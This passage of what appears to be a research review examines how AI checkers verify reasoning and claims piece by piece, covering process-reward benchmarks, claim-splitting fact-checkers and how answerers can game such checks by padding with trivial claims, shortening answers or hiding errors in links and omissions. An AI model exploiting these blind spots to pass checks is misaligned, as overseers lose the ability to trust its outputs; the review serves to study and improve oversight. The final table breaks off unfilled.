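Models that learned from human solutions reasoned better, even though they reached the right answer only slightly more often. But the two kinds of checker hardly differ in the last two rows. The figures for wrong steps are also imprecise, because the 4.4% would be 0.6% if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 8.3% if one rater was enough.

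The checker trained on outcomes seems to have learned to check steps. Its verdicts matched the step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for it than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to maths, where bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer.

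Their step-trained checker had only 1,560 labelled solutions to learn from. OpenAI collected about 800,000 step labels for *Let's Verify Step by Step*, covering 75,000 solutions to harder, competition-style problems. Labellers first had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. Most of the solutions they saw had a wrong final answer, but the best checker at the time had rated them highly, so it must have misjudged at least one step in each.

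The step-trained checker was clearly better at choosing among solutions. On 234 questions from recent maths, physics and chemistry exams, it picked a solution with the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained checker and 61.3% for a majority vote. Because the two checkers had been trained on different solutions, the OpenAI team also trained smaller checkers on identical solutions, with either step or outcome labels. The large step-trained checker replaced the human labellers in this comparison. The small checkers trained on step labels did better at every dataset size.

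Because step labels stop at the first error, they convey the same information as outcome labels about a correct solution. For a wrong solution, they also show where the first mistake is. A checker trained on outcomes has to infer which of perhaps 16 steps was wrong, and the OpenAI team believes this explains the difference. They also think their results are compatible with those of Uesato and colleagues, since a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of outcome labels.

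Later work has looked for substitutes that are easier to obtain. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a checker reason before it judges a solution and rewards it only for predicting the outcome correctly. This also improves its judgment of steps. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a step checker without step labels. But in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a checker trained on automatically generated labels did very badly at locating errors, and the best checker in the comparison was trained with large-scale step supervision.

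### Better training is not easier checking

These experiments show that step labels can help train a checker, but not that dividing a solution into steps helps a weak checker find errors. Both checkers in the OpenAI experiment read solutions in the same line-by-line format. Both were also versions of GPT-4, as was the answerer, so neither was weak by comparison. The checkers also had to choose the best of many attempts rather than accept or reject a single one.

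The people who labelled the steps had more help or expertise than a weak checker would. OpenAI's labellers knew the correct final answer, and those of Uesato and colleagues had a full reference solution. Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, who only had to find errors in solutions already split into steps. These experts still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem themselves, which made them slower and less accurate, so Zheng and colleagues then gave them reference solutions. This is informal evidence, but it suggests that checkers still need to understand the problem when a solution is split into steps.

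### How well checkers find the wrong step

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade-school maths to olympiads, written by 12 open models. A checker has to name the first wrong step or declare the solution correct. Zheng and colleagues had three experts label each solution, then added up to two more until three agreed. They discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three experts agreed. Among the wrong solutions that remained, the first three experts had all agreed on 67% of the grade-school ones but only 48% of those from the hardest set. For correct solutions, the figures were 96% and 80%.

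The benchmark's F1 score, unlike the one fact-checkers use, is the harmonic mean of the share of wrong solutions in which the checker correctly identifies the faulty step and the share of correct solutions it accepts. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 in 2024, which left later models little room to improve. Small models scored far lower, with Llama 3.1 8B, for example, at 5.1.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compared two small models with guessing at finding the first error in ProcessBench solutions known to be wrong. The models found it 49% to 52% of the time on grade-school problems and 28% to 38% of the time on harder ones, while the best guess based on position alone was right 18% to 23% of the time. So weak checkers can find some errors in stepwise solutions, but the test could not measure false alarms and did not include the same solutions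 without steps.

*PRMBench* (2025) tests whether checkers can find errors beyond the first one. According to *GPRM* (2026), they have to identify every wrong step. An AI model created the test cases by inserting mistakes into correct solutions from PRM800K, and people checked the results. Inserting errors takes less work than finding them, but the inserted errors may not resemble those that models make naturally.

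*Hard2Verify* (October 2025) uses natural errors in solutions to much harder problems. Its 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems come from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and most require a proof or another open-ended answer. The 52 annotators, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, had official solutions and could use software. They still needed an average of 90 minutes to label each solution and 63 minutes to review it, more than 500 hours in all. Three rounds of review settled disagreements.

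The published results give these rates for four of the 29 checkers:

| Checker | Wrong steps detected | False alarms on steps | Wrong solutions detected | False alarms on solutions | First error located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 6% | 94% | 14% | 63% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 57% | 7% | 77% | 10% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 3% | 59% | 2% | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 2% | 16% | 2% | 1% |

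Weak checkers failed mainly by accepting almost everything, even though the solutions were already split into steps. The checkers' ranking roughly matched their ability to solve such problems, and *Hard2Verify* suggests that a checker may need some of that ability. The models are now a year or more old, so the best scores today are probably higher, but the lower rows still show what happens when the problems are too hard for the checker.

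GPT-5 detected a larger share of wrong solutions than of wrong steps, partly because of the labelling convention. A step that rests on an error also counts as wrong, so a wrong solution has almost five wrong steps on average, and flagging any one of them rejects the solution. False alarms accumulated less than the ten-piece model would predict. With about nine steps per solution and independent false alarms, GPT-5 would have rejected around 40% of the correct solutions, but it rejected 14% (6 out of 42). Many of its false alarms must have fallen on correct steps in wrong solutions.

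*Hard2Verify* also tested whether checkers do better if they have to judge every step. The team gave 23 models solutions that were already divided into steps. They first asked only for the first wrong step, then asked for a verdict on every step and counted the first one marked wrong as the model's answer. Of the ten models that scored highest when asked only for the first wrong step, eight improved, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose F1 rose from 52.5 to 62.8. Of the other 13, nine got worse, including GPT-4.1, which fell from 21.3 to 11.9. Judging every step tended to help only the stronger models, whereas splitting tended to help the weaker checkers in Hu and colleagues' fact-checking experiment.

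Longer reasoning also raised gpt-oss-120B's F1 on individual steps from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 verdicts, each reached with little reasoning, made almost no difference for the smaller gpt-oss model.

The three answerers judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had got right when solving. The team takes this as a sign that checking is easier than solving, but it is weak evidence. An answerer that accepted all of its own steps would judge correctly the same share it had got right, so exceeding that share doesn't take much skill at checking.

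*AgentProcessBench* (2026) applies step labels to the actions of AI agents that use tools. The best checker, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, judged 81.6% of steps correctly but located the first error only 65.8% of the time. An early mistake can cause later ones, and it is easier to notice that something has gone wrong than to find where it began.

### Right answers from wrong steps

The ticket calculation ends with the correct price, £53, because step 4 contains a second mistake that cancels the first. Someone who checked only the final answer would accept it. Uesato and colleagues found similar cases. In one problem, a boat takes on two litres of water for every ten feet it travels. The model wrote that the boat took on 0.2 litres for every ten feet, made further mistakes and still arrived at the correct total of 16 litres.

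Solutions that reach the right final answer despite a wrong step are more common on hard problems. Among the ProcessBench solutions with a right final answer, experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems, 18.8% and 32.2% in two sets of competition problems, and 51.8% in the hardest set. These figures come from a selected sample of solutions by open models from 2024, so they are not error rates for current models. They suggest the final answer becomes a poorer guide to the reasoning as problems get harder.

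That also weakens labels derived from final answers. Math-Shepherd, an automatic checker, was trained on estimates of how often a model reached the right answer from each step. It scored 31.5 on ProcessBench, while a checker of about the same size trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 56.5. The two started from different models, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

People also agree less on these errors. When Uesato and colleagues' annotators looked for the first mistake in the training solutions, they agreed 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. When they judged whether right-answer solutions were sound throughout, they agreed 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.34. Uesato and colleagues explain that a wrong answer usually comes from a clear mistake, whereas a bad step in a right-answer solution can be subtle. Most of these solutions were sound, which would also lower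 kappa, as with the physicians who reviewed medical facts.

In the opposite case, a solution has a wrong answer but experts find no wrong step. Zheng and colleagues discarded these solutions, which made up less than 1% of the total and came mostly from olympiad problems. Some may have had a faulty reference answer, but others may have contained an error not visible in any single step, and a test of splitting would need to keep those.

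### Labels outside mathematics

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024) presents REVEAL, a benchmark for reasoning that combines facts with inferences. REVEAL labels each step separately for its relevance to the question, its logic and its support in evidence, because a single label wouldn't show which of these the step fails. For example, a step might say "Drug D cut relapses by 30% in the 2019 trial, so it prevented almost a third of them." The inference is sound and relevant, but the trial report does not support the 30%. Separate labels also make it easier to judge steps after the first error, because a step's logic can be valid even if its premise is false.

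Outside maths, researchers sometimes insert errors themselves to avoid paying experts to find them. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) uses 225 chains of medical reasoning and a corrupted copy of each, labelled with the position of the inserted error.

### Where does a missing case go?

Labels apply to written steps, so they can't directly mark something a solution leaves out. Every written step may be correct even if a proof omits a case it has to cover, or a calculation depends on an unstated assumption that adults and children respond alike to a drug. Annotation guidelines deal with such omissions by assigning the error to one of the written steps.

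Under the PRM800K instructions, labellers mark the final answer as wrong when a solution leaves out a case. The example given solves x² + x = 0 by rewriting it as x(x + 1) = 0, stating that one can divide by x if x is not 0, and concluding that x = −1. The steps before the conclusion are correct, but the labeller should reject the conclusion because the solution leaves out the case x = 0. Zheng and colleagues told annotators to count a step as wrong if it lacked a crucial condition or justification, and otherwise left the decision to the annotators' expertise.

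*Hard2Verify* has the most detailed rule for gaps in a proof. If the proof as a whole omits a case, annotators mark its last step as wrong. If the gap is in the argument for an intermediate result, they mark the step that states the result and every later step that depends on it. In the guidelines' example, a proof about all real numbers treats positive and negative numbers separately but proves the positive case only for whole numbers, so the step that concludes the positive case is wrong. The proof also omits zero, but the guidelines do not mention this.

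These rules make labels more consistent, but they put the error label on a step where a reader would not see the problem. A checker that compares "therefore x = −1" only with the line before it may find nothing wrong, and has to go back to the original equation to notice the lost solution. A checker that correctly objects to an incomplete list of cases also gets no credit for locating the error if the label is on the conclusion.

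Automatic checkers do overlook such gaps. In one *Hard2Verify* solution, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a proof into cases and left one out. The annotators rejected the step, but Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted it. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general result after proving it for a single value, and Seed-OSS-36B accepted that as well. (A formal proof checker such as Lean would have rejected both.)

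Another option is to label omissions separately. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) scores each statement in an AI-written medical note and adds a completeness score for each of the patient's problems. In one example, the plan for a patient with neck strain left out an MRI scan, and the checker gave that problem a completeness score of 0.11 out of 1. No single statement had to be marked wrong for the omission, but the checker had to detect that the plan needed the scan.

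## Do errors move into what the pieces leave out?

A checker that judges only the pieces of an answer will miss any error that no piece contains. The relocation argument goes further. It holds that splitting also encourages errors of this kind, so that some of the errors it seems to remove have only moved out of the checker's sight. The argument has three premises:

1. The checker judges only the pieces, and nothing else affects the result.
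2. Some errors lie in no piece.
3. If developers train or select an answerer for passing these checks, it will tend towards errors that lie in no piece, because they cost it nothing.

If the first two premises hold, some errors get through whatever the answerer does. For errors to move, the answerer also has to respond to the checks. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong and the pieces reveal the error in 14 of them. If training removes those 14 errors and changes nothing else, 6 wrong answers remain. If training instead removes 7 of the 14 and turns the other 7 into hidden errors, 13 remain. In both cases every remaining wrong answer passes, so the developer sees a perfect score and cannot tell which has happened. Splitting still reduces the number of wrong answers in both cases, but the score can improve much faster than the answers do.

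The answer about drug D shows three places where an error can hide:

| Where the error lies | Example | What a checker needs to see it |
|---|---|---|
| In content the splitter dropped | The answer gives the reduction as 30%, but no piece mentions it | The original answer beside the pieces |
| In a link between pieces | The answer wrongly says the regulator approved the drug because of the 2019 trial | The sentence that makes the link, and evidence about it |
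| In a fact the answer never stated | Patients in the trial suffered liver damage | Knowledge from outside the answer |

Splitters drop a lot of content. As described earlier, VeriScore's splitter missed 44% of the checkable details in Copilot's answers. Some of this loss is random. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran VeriScore twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. An answerer can't exploit random losses, and splitting an answer several times might recover some of the missing claims. Systematic losses are more worrying because an answerer could exploit them. For example, if a splitter always skips ambiguous sentences, an answerer could gain by being ambiguous wherever it is unsure.

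### True claims in a false account

Every claim in a text can be true while the text as a whole is false. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) shows this with biographies that combine facts about different people with the same name. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to an American football figure, so no Dick Hanley had both dates. FActScore gives the biography 100% because Wikipedia supports each claim for one man or the other.

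Chiang and Lee collected 500 such names and had models write biographies from retrieved Wikipedia passages. Three annotators checked 300 of the biographies in two ways. They first judged each claim alone, as FActScore does. They then grouped the claims that a reader would take to be about one person and checked the whole group against a single person's page.

| Model | Claims judged alone | Claims judged by person |
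|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Chiang and Lee chose the names for their ambiguity, so mix-ups are probably much rarer in ordinary biographies. The change in ranking matters more to whether errors move into what the pieces leave out. Llama 2 beats Tulu 2 when annotators judge claims alone but loses when they judge them by person. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama 2 was good at copying sentences from the retrieved passages, which gave its claims a source, but worse at keeping the people apart. A developer who picked the model with the higher claim-by-claim score would have picked the one that mixed people up more. Selecting by the score can therefore favour hidden errors even when, as here, nobody has trained the models to exploit it.

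The order of events is another kind of link. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built the MontageLie benchmark from 1,303 summaries of television episodes and literary texts. GPT-4o-mini listed the events in each summary, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a new account in which they happened in the shuffled order. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. The false version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence. Annotators reviewed 200 of the false accounts and found that almost all changed the meaning but left the individual events intact.

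Checkers then scored true and false accounts against the source. GPT-4o-mini reached an AUROC of 64.2% when it judged each account as a whole (guessing gets 50%). FActScore, which splits accounts into claims, got 50.5% with the same model as its judge, so splitting removed nearly all of the model's ability to tell true accounts from false ones. AlignScore, which checks sentence by sentence, got 56.6%.

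A stronger judge than GPT-4o-mini would probably do better on whole accounts, but it would help much less with the separate claims, because those are true. An AI model wrote all the false accounts, so they show what a claim-by-claim checker can miss, but not how often real answers mislead in this way.

### Errors of omission

Facts that an answer omits are harder to study because a researcher first has to decide what the answer should have included. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, avoided this problem by starting from complete reasoning and damaging it. Each of their 800 participants saw an image, a short description of a situation, and an AI model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers had left some of the reasoning intact, and in the rest they had removed an important premise or step, inserted a contradiction or made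 up a detail. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% |
| With an omission | 39.4% |
| With a contradiction | 69.0% |
| With a fabrication | 66.3% |

People reported omissions only 24 percentage points more often than they raised false alarms, compared with 54 points for contradictions. Of those who saw reasoning with an omission, 27.5% both missed it and either agreed strongly with the verdict or said they would trust the system, about twice the share for the other errors. Confident wording such as "definitely" or "it is evident that" also made people less likely to report an error, most noticeably for omissions.

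AI checkers had the same weakness. Six models detected 30% to 68% of the omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of the contradictions. Repeating the check recovered only some of the missed omissions. In a test with five attempts per item, the checker detected an omission in 28.4% of attempts. If its misses had been independent, it would have found about 81% of the omissions at least once. It found 42% and missed the rest in all five attempts.

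Omissions were also the most common error when Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 assess reasoning that models had written themselves. The paper reports omissions in 56% to 68% of the chains assessed, but it also reports an overall error rate of only 23% for GPT-5.2's own chains, so the higher figures may be percentages of the errors rather than of all chains.

Moral judgments about images differ from most answers that someone would want to check, because people disagree about them and a reader may think a missing premise is too obvious to state. Some readers who "missed" an omission may therefore have reasonably judged that nothing was wrong. In a medical answer, the missing fact could matter more and be harder to guess.

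The participants also read the whole chain of reasoning, so splitting cannot have caused their misses. This weakens the part of the relocation argument that concerns omissions. A checker who switches from whole answers to pieces loses some ability to notice bad links, as the MontageLie results show, but may have had little ability to notice omissions in the first place. Someone who has never heard of drug D will miss the liver damage whether they read the whole answer or a list of claims.

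### What happens when claim scores become rewards

Developers who train models to be more factual often use a claim-by-claim score as the reward, and this creates the pressure that the relocation argument describes. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) point out that an answer with one correct fact gets the same perfect precision as an answer with fifty, and is much easier to produce. A model could also score well by reciting the same accurate encyclopedia article in reply to every question. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

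In one study, answers lost detail in the first stage of training. A model wrote ten answers to each question and learned to imitate the one with the highest precision. Averaged over six benchmarks, its precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. One method for the next stage trained the model on pairs of answers of similar length, so that it could not gain by being brief. The lost detail came back and precision reached 67.8%, but an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time.

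Their main method rewards three things at once:

reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × R

F is the number of supported claims and T the number of all claims. R is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. Training with different weights gave these averages:

| What the reward includes | Precision | Supported claims | Preferred to original |
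|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Answers became more detailed when precision was the only reward. The "+ 1" in the formula probably contributed, because it penalises very short answers. The drug D answer, with three true claims out of four, has a precision score of 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60. Deleting the false claim raises the score to 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. Adding seven true claims about the history of the regulator then raises it to 10 ÷ 11 = 0.91, although they give the patient no information about the drug.

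The judge's preferences suggest that models did learn to add such claims. Rewarding detail as well as precision produced the highest precision in the table, but the judge liked those answers least. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that general statements with little bearing on the question had inflated the scores for both detail and precision. Adding relevance to the reward largely solved the problem, though precision was one or two points lower than with a reward for precision alone.

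Independent evidence is less clear. Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods of factuality training, including this one, and compared them on the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B. None did significantly better than the model without such training, apart from one small gain and one artefact of very short answers. The artefact came from FAITH, a method whose reward suits short quiz answers. After FAITH training, the model's biographies contained 0.6 claims on average, down from 27.6. FAITH had the highest precision, 37.4%, but its recall fell from 47.2% to 1.9%.

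Amatya and colleagues also looked for filler, meaning claims that are true but do not address the question. The reward used by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues rose with the number of filler claims in an answer, and 36% of the biographies from the model trained on it contained some. That share was no higher than for the other methods with long answers, which ranged up to about 46%, so there is no sign here that training on this reward increased filler. But Amatya and colleagues used only a tenth of the original amount of training for this method, so the model may not have had time to learn to add filler.

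Other developers have built countermeasures into their rewards. *Only Say What You Know* describes its reward terms for detail and relevance as a way to prevent degenerate solutions such as overly short answers. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a list of expected facts, prepared before training, with rewards for general quality and a penalty for excessive length.

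These studies support the third premise in a limited form. Models trained to pass claim checks can start giving short or off-topic answers, which leave out information the user asked for. None of the studies counted false links or misleading omissions before and after training, so we don't know whether training replaced any false claims with these errors.

### Deleting doubtful claims

Instead of training the answerer, a developer can delete its least certain claims. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, developed a way to do this with a statistical guarantee. The user chooses a target, say that 80% of answers should contain no false claim. The method then works as follows:

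1. A model splits each of a set of sample answers into claims and gives every claim a confidence score. One way to score a claim is to have the model answer the question five more times and count how many of the new answers include it.
2. People check the sample claims. For each answer, the method finds the lowest cut-off at which all the remaining claims are true.
3. It ranks these cut-offs and picks one high enough for the target. With 50 sample answers and a target of 80%, it takes the 41st lowest.
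4. For a new answer, it deletes every claim below the chosen cut-off and merges the rest into a text.

If the new question resembles the sample questions, the cut-off it needs is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that it is no higher than the 41st is at least 41 out of 51, or just over 80%. The guarantee applies to the average over many questions, not to each answer.

Deleting about half of the claims in GPT-4's biographies raised the share without a false claim from between 25% and 30% to about 80%. For answers to questions that people had typed into Google, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 points. The shortened biographies were still readable but contained less information. One paragraph about a Romanian activist and historian shrank to the years of his birth and death, his nationality, his region and the words "political activist".

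For drug D, the method might delete the 30% figure and keep the trial's date, its size and the regulator's approval. The result would contain no false number, but a patient could no longer learn from it how well the drug works. Deletion can also create a misleading omission. If the original answer had mentioned the liver damage but only one of the five extra answers had, the method could delete the warning and keep the favourable claims.

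The proof also relies on an assumption about merging:

the merged text is supported ⟺ every claim in it is supported

Mohri and Hashimoto call this natural if merging neither adds nor removes claims. The biography of Dick Hanley and the reordered stories are counterexamples, because the text as a whole is unsupported even though every claim in it is supported. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) notes that the original method treats support for each claim as sufficient for the factuality of the whole output. Merging can also introduce simpler errors. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports that biographies rebuilt from claims that should all have been true were only 92.7% to 94.4% factual. The researchers read 20 of the flawed biographies and traced the errors in five to the merging.

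An empty answer meets the guarantee. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that the method often produced empty or uninformative answers when the target was high. They propose also measuring whether an answer still contains enough correct information to resolve the question. The shortened drug D answer would fail that test if someone had asked how well the drug works.

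The guarantee failed when the sample answers came from a different model than the new ones, especially in mathematics. It also failed when the researchers replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the sample restored the guarantee but produced more empty answers. The method would also have a problem if an answerer changed in response to the checks, because the old sample would no longer represent its answers.

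A model can also learn to leave out doubtful details. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) trained a model on answers from which researchers had removed only as much uncertain content as each requested level of factuality required. At the same level of factuality, its answers were generally more informative than those of a model given the same instructions without this training. This reduces the loss of detail and lets the user choose how much to accept, but the user isn't told which details are missing.

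### Checking the links

If hidden errors lie in the links between claims, a checker could judge claims together. Each method so far deals with one kind of link. Chiang and Lee's score, which groups claims by person, catches mixed-up identities. An automatic version gave Llama 2 86.4%, while human annotators gave it 78.4%, so the automatic version caught only about half of the drop in score that people found.

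To catch reordered events, Zheng, Lapata and Pan developed DoveScore. It separates events from descriptions, checks each one, and then compares the order of the correct events in the answer with their order in the source:

DoveScore = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D

E and D are the shares of events and descriptions that are correct, α is the proportion of claims that are events, and O is the share of pairs of events in the right order. If an account has three true events and one true description, but one of the three pairs of events is reversed, O is 2/3 and the score is 0.75 × 1 × 0.67 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.75. The same account would score 1 under FActScore.

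On MontageLie, DoveScore reached an AUROC of 65.3%, compared with 50.5% for FActScore. But GPT-4o-mini scored 64.2% when it checked the whole account without splitting it, so DoveScore's extra work only made up for what splitting had lost. When the false account differed only slightly from the true one, DoveScore did no better than the whole-account check.

DoveScore would also accept the false causal link in the drug D answer, because the trial did come before the approval. Chiang and Lee give a more obvious example, the claim that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. They say neither their method nor earlier ones test for this kind of error.

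A judge that sees the surrounding text can still miss a false link between claims if it gives a verdict only on each claim by itself. Wanner and colleagues' DnDScore uses context this way. The judge could read the words "because of this" and still correctly accept the claim that the regulator approved drug D in 2021. Even if the splitter adds the link as a separate claim, the checker can't reject it without evidence about why the regulator approved the drug.

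### Looking for what is missing

Recall scores are the most common response to omissions. The simplest ones, such as F1@K, depend on the number of supported claims. Using such a count as a training reward can backfire. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues rewarded detail as well as precision, they got longer answers that the judge rated worse.

A list of expected facts gives a better target, because irrelevant claims don't count towards it. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) generate such lists automatically in *Beyond Precision*. Their system retrieves documents about the question, extracts facts from them, and has a model rate how relevant and central each fact is. An answer's weighted recall is the total importance of the facts it covers, divided by the total importance of all facts on the list.

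Suppose that the list for drug D contains four facts, weighted by importance: the 13% reduction (1), the liver damage (1), the approval in 2021 (0.5) and the number of patients (0.25). An answer that omits the liver damage but gets the rest right covers three of the four facts, or 75%. Its weighted recall is 1.75 ÷ 2.75, or 64%. The user can't tell from either figure which fact is missing, so the checker would do better to show them the uncovered facts.

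Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do substantially better on precision than on recall, but this holds for only two of their three sets of questions. On biographies, for example, GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 13.3% and a recall of 9.1%. On the third set, LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. Precision on biographies was very low, and most claims were neither supported nor contradicted, which suggests that the retrieved documents lacked much of the relevant information. A list of facts built from the same documents to measure recall would probably be incomplete too. If no document mentions the liver damage, an answer can omit it and still have perfect recall.

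A checker can also simply ask what is missing. Park and colleagues tried three sets of instructions for an AI checker, which give these balanced accuracies:

| Instructions | Omissions detected | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for any error | 31% | 20% | 55.5% |
| Look for errors of several named types | 79% | 20% | 79.5% |
| Look for omissions | 90% | 50% | 70% |

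Naming the types of error for the checker more than doubled detection without adding false alarms. Asking only about omissions found a few more errors, but the checker then objected to half of the intact reasoning. Every answer leaves something out, so a checker told to find an omission can usually name one.

The image and the description contained what the checker needed to notice the gap. With drug D, the necessary fact is in the trial report, and a checker without the report has nothing to compare the answer with. The checker could still ask the answerer a standard question, such as whether the trial ran to its planned end. If the answerer says it did, the omission becomes a false claim that the checker can look up. This works only for omissions that someone thought to ask about.

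### Formal proof as the limiting case

Formal proof is the most extreme form of splitting. In a formal language such as Lean, the checker accepts a step only if its premises have already been proved or assumed. A proof that leaves out a case fails, because the step that combines the cases needs a proof of each one. The checker therefore examines every link and premise within the proof.

The statement at the end of the proof still needs checking. The checking program confirms that it follows from the definitions and assumptions, but cannot check whether it expresses what someone meant. In the drug D trial, 69 of 200 patients on placebo relapsed and 60 of 200 on the drug. One formal proof could show that this is a relative reduction of more than 13%, and another that it is an absolute reduction of 4.5 percentage points. Both would be valid, but a patient might want to know only one of them.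 Neither would show that the numbers in the trial report are correct.

A badly chosen statement can even be true for an irrelevant reason. Suppose someone wants to know whether drug D works in children and writes "In every trial of drug D in children, relapses fell." If there have been no trials in children, the statement is true in standard logic because no trial contradicts it. The program would accept the proof, even though it provides no information about whether the drug works in children.

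This is the clearest example of the relocation argument, since every remaining error lies outside the steps. But those errors can occur only in a small, known part of the work. Landymore reported that the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026 would fill about 60,000 pages. To check whether it proves the right theorem, a mathematician needs to read only the final statement and the definitions and assumptions behind it. That takes some expertise, but far less than following the proof.

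Ordinary answers have no such statement to inspect. Kekatos and colleagues surveyed 121 works and found none that formally specifies how to turn a public claim into a checkable one. They suggest automatic translation into a formal language as a possible basis. They also note that rewriting a claim to stand alone, as current splitters do, leaves open which population, period and measure it refers to. Someone would have to settle all three for "drug D cut relapses" before a proof could begin, and no later check would catch a wrong choice.

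## Should the answering model or the checker choose the pieces?

The answerer, the checker or a third model can divide an answer, and each would probably divide it differently. The answer about drug D gives the wrong figure for relapses, credits the approval to the wrong trial and leaves out the liver damage. If the answerer chose the pieces, it might offer the trial's date and size and the year of approval, all of which are true. A patient acting as the checker might ask whether the drug is safe, which the answer doesn't mention. A third model would probably list the four claims in the text and drop the words "because of this".

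One reason to let the answering model choose the pieces is that it should have more information about how its answer fits together, such as where each figure came from and which steps depend on which. Any other splitter has to guess this from the text. But the answering model can also choose pieces that make the answer look better than it is, either deliberately or because training rewarded it for passing checks.

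The checker has no incentive to make the answer look good, and it can choose pieces that address its own questions. But a weak checker may not recognize which parts are difficult. For example, someone who has never read a trial report is unlikely to ask whether the trial stopped early.

A third model has no incentive to favour the answer unless its developers reward it for favourable verdicts. However, it does not have access to the answerer's reasons and may not have been given the checker's purpose. If it is a copy of the answerer, it may also miss the same errors. Most of the fact-checking systems described earlier use a third model, while in mathematics the answerer usually writes its own steps.

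### Padding an answer with safe claims

An answerer influences the pieces even when a third model does the splitting, because the splitter works from what the answerer wrote. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed how much this can distort a score. They trained models to write two kinds of bad biography. One kind stated facts that are true of almost anyone, and the other repeated a few easy facts in different words. These were the scores for Mistral 7B, a small open model:

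| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Trivial facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |

Even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, scored 82.2% after training on trivial facts.

Padding can also hide errors. Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies, made about half of the supported claims false, and added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals.

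Core is a filter that counters this by choosing which claims count. It works between the splitter and the judge:

1. A model estimates p, the probability that a claim is true given only trivial statements about the subject, such as "this person exists". The claim's weight is −log p, so an obvious claim has a weight near zero and a surprising one has a large weight.
2. Another model looks for pairs of claims in which one implies the other. Core may keep only one claim from each pair.
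3. Core picks the permitted set with the largest total weight, and the judge checks only those claims.

The claim that Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969 implies that he was a pilot. If a splitter lists both, the answerer gets credit twice for one fact. Core keeps the more informative claim.

With Core, the corrupted biographies never scored higher than the originals. But the filter also changes the scores of honest answers. On medical questions, the score for Mistral's ordinary answers fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. Jiang and colleagues warn that Core does not stop every way of inflating a score. Because it only removes claims, it also doesn't address omissions, which are one of the places where errors would go according to the relocation argument.

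### When an AI model divides the task for people

Xu and colleagues let GPT-5-mini decide how to split each question into subtasks and which subtasks people had to answer. The model answered every subtask and gave its confidence in each answer. People then had to answer those on which its confidence was below 0.8, and the model combined all the answers into a final one. On average, it made 8.86 subtasks per question and sent 20% of them to people.

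The researchers used the method only on questions where the model had been least confident, 122 of them in the final test. The table shows majority-vote accuracy. Its last column also includes questions from outside the final test, some from pilot rounds.

| Task | Questions | People alone | AI alone | With subtasks | Subtasks sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
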